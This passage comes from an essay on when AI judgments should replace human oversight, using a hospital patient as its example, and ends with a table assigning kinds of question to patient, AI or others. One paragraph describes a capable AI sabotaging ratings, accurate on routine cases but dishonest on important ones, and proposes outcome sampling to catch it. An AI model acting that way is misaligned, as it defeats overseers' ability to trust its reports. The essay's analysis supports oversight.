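People's authority about their own preferences doesn't extend to other people's, so companies can't use it to defend their raters' judgments about what others want. Someone paid to judge which of two replies a patient would prefer is predicting another person's preference, and nothing in the definition of a preference makes that prediction accurate. GPT-5.4 was already better than another person at predicting which of two lives someone would choose.

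The woman is better placed to say what she wants, and her preference defines the correct answer. But any single reply she gives may differ from her settled answer, which an AI might predict more reliably.

If she makes up her mind while answering, she would score 100% for accuracy even if someone had flattered her into her answer, so the score can't show whether the process worked. To find that out, the hospital has to check whether her answer lasts, what information she had and who influenced her.

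The claim also doesn't extend from preferences to morality. Moral realists hold that nearly everyone in a society can prefer something that is wrong, and the definition of a preference doesn't refute this view. Jain and colleagues themselves say there may be no good way to obtain reference answers for moral reasoning.

These objections don't refute the narrower claim that a person's considered answer about what they want determines whether other answers to that question are right.

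### The case against human oversight

Some researchers think people should do much less overseeing. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, human-AI teams often did worse than one of the partners alone, and people found it harder to contribute when the AI performed better. Teams were more likely to succeed when the people were better than the AI, or when the AI did only part of the task.

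Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people are bad at overseeing AI because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow its advice less when it would help most. Himmelreich concludes that decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI. If they don't, Himmelreich thinks third parties may make the commitment for them.

The DeepMind results support part of this argument. The AI's measured confidence, rather than anyone's feeling that a sentence was easy, determined who judged each sentence, so raters could not override the AI where it was strong. But a promise to defer to the AI on every sentence would have left accuracy at 87.7% instead of 89.3%. A sensible commitment would cover only cases where tests show the AI does better, and would end when the AI or the cases change.

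Both arguments depend on a standard for scoring the person and the AI. They apply well to questions such as whether an operation will succeed, or whether a patient will still be doing her exercises in six weeks, because the outcome will show who was right. A hospital could reasonably require its surgeons to use the AI's forecast of success, since surgeons make such forecasts for the patient's benefit.

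They don't show that the hospital may bind the patient to the AI's choice of treatment. She may prefer to live with her pain, and the AI has no record of judging that question better than she does. She might still ask the AI to choose for her, but she could withdraw the request. Moral disputes mostly lack such a record too, because nobody can produce a score showing that the AI is the better judge.

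Pain falls in between, since a measurement could in principle have a better record than a person's report, though current scans don't.

Even on factual questions, oversight is meant to catch deliberate errors as well as improve the average answer. Jain and colleagues warn that a very capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings it gives. A good average record is weak evidence against sabotage, since an AI could be accurate on routine cases and dishonest on a few important ones. A hospital can follow the AI's forecast in each case and still have people compare a random sample of them with what happened to the patients. Those checkers need access to the outcomes, but they don't need to forecast better than the AI.

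### Fixed authority at a falling cost

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes that the boundary of human authority should stay where it is as AI becomes more capable, while exercising that authority takes less effort. It argues that an AI isn't entitled to make a decision just because it can predict the results better than any engineer. Gholinejad labels this an opinion and reports no measured effect of the system built on it.

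A simple model in the paper shows why cost matters. Suppose a team can read 100 changes to its software each week. Each change relies on five recorded facts about the project, each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date, and a reader catches 80% of the changes that rest on an outdated fact. About 23% of changes will rest on at least one. If AI agents make 100 changes a week, about 5 of these slip through. If they make 1,000, the team can read only a tenth of them, and about 208 slip through. An automatic check that covered every change and caught 90% of the affected ones would cut that to about 23. (The inputs are illustrative, and many of the changes that slip through would be harmless.)

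Gholinejad therefore wants people to approve the decisions and agreements that the software must respect, instead of reading every change. There are far fewer decisions and agreements than changes, and machines would check each change against them.

A hospital could do something similar. The woman might decide once to consider only treatments with less than a 1% risk of permanent nerve damage, and that she and her partner will keep at least £10,000 in savings. The AI could then discard dozens of unsuitable plans without asking her, and come back when a plan fits or when she might want to reconsider a limit. She would still control the decision but answer far fewer questions.

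An automatic check against a patient's recorded wishes works only while the record is right. The check can't detect that she has changed her mind, so a wish she expressed in March could rule out the operation she wants in June. Each recorded decision needs a date, her own wording and a time for asking her again. The hospital has to enforce that time itself, because an AI that is confident enough of her answer gains nothing by asking.

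Designers of oversight systems should save a reviewer's time by giving her fewer, better-prepared questions, not by making each one quicker to tap through. She then has more time for the questions that remain.

The boundary also shouldn't stay fixed for every kind of question. Gholinejad's argument is about who is entitled to decide, so it fits consent and the use of the family's savings. It doesn't justify preserving a surgeon's authority over forecasts that the AI now makes better, since that would only preserve the surgeon's errors.

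### Who should answer each kind of question

When to ask a question again depends on why the earlier answer counted. A test of whether people or the AI forecast better needs repeating when the AI changes, even if the patients are the same. A patient's preference can change without any software update, and her consent covers only the plan she agreed to. The table applies this to the hospital.

| Kind of question | Who answers | What help they see | When to ask again | What shows failure |
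|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that later events will check, such as whether the operation will succeed | The AI, using facts from the patient | The patient's records and her answers about things they leave out | Compare forecasts with outcomes every year, and whenever the AI changes | Far more or fewer than 60 in 100 patients improve when the AI says 60% |
| A fact on which the AI has low confidence and people have tested better | Several people, by majority | Sources and quotations, without the AI's verdict, for as long as tests show that these help | Retest when the AI changes or the people gain experience | The AI alone does as well, or people do worse with help than without it |
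| Present pain or feeling | The patient | A clear question and an explanation of the scale, with no machine reading beforehand | Daily while it matters, and at once if a measurement disagrees | Her rating changes with the wording, or staff dismiss it because of one scan |
| A preference she has already formed | The patient | The relevant facts and her own earlier words | On another day before anything irreversible, and when her situation changes | She approves two summaries that contradict each other |
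| A preference she has yet to form, or a choice between options on a par | The patient | Facts and examples first, then the AI's recommendation with the best case against it | After a delay, until her answer settles or she chooses to stay undecided | Patients choose whatever the AI recommends, even when the recommendation is reversed |
| What a patient who can't answer would want | A relative or another authorised person | Her own dated words, with the AI's inference shown separately | As soon as she can answer for herself | In tests on people who can still answer, the AI does no better than the most common answer |
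| A moral dispute, or a conflict between groups | The people or body with the right to decide | The best case for each side, and where the groups agree | On a fixed date, and when important new facts or arguments appear | Members can't explain the decision except by citing the AI, or an affected group had no say |
| Consent | The patient | The material risks, and any problem the AI has found | Before each new procedure, and whenever the plan changes | She can't say what she agreed to, or the hospital acted before she answered |
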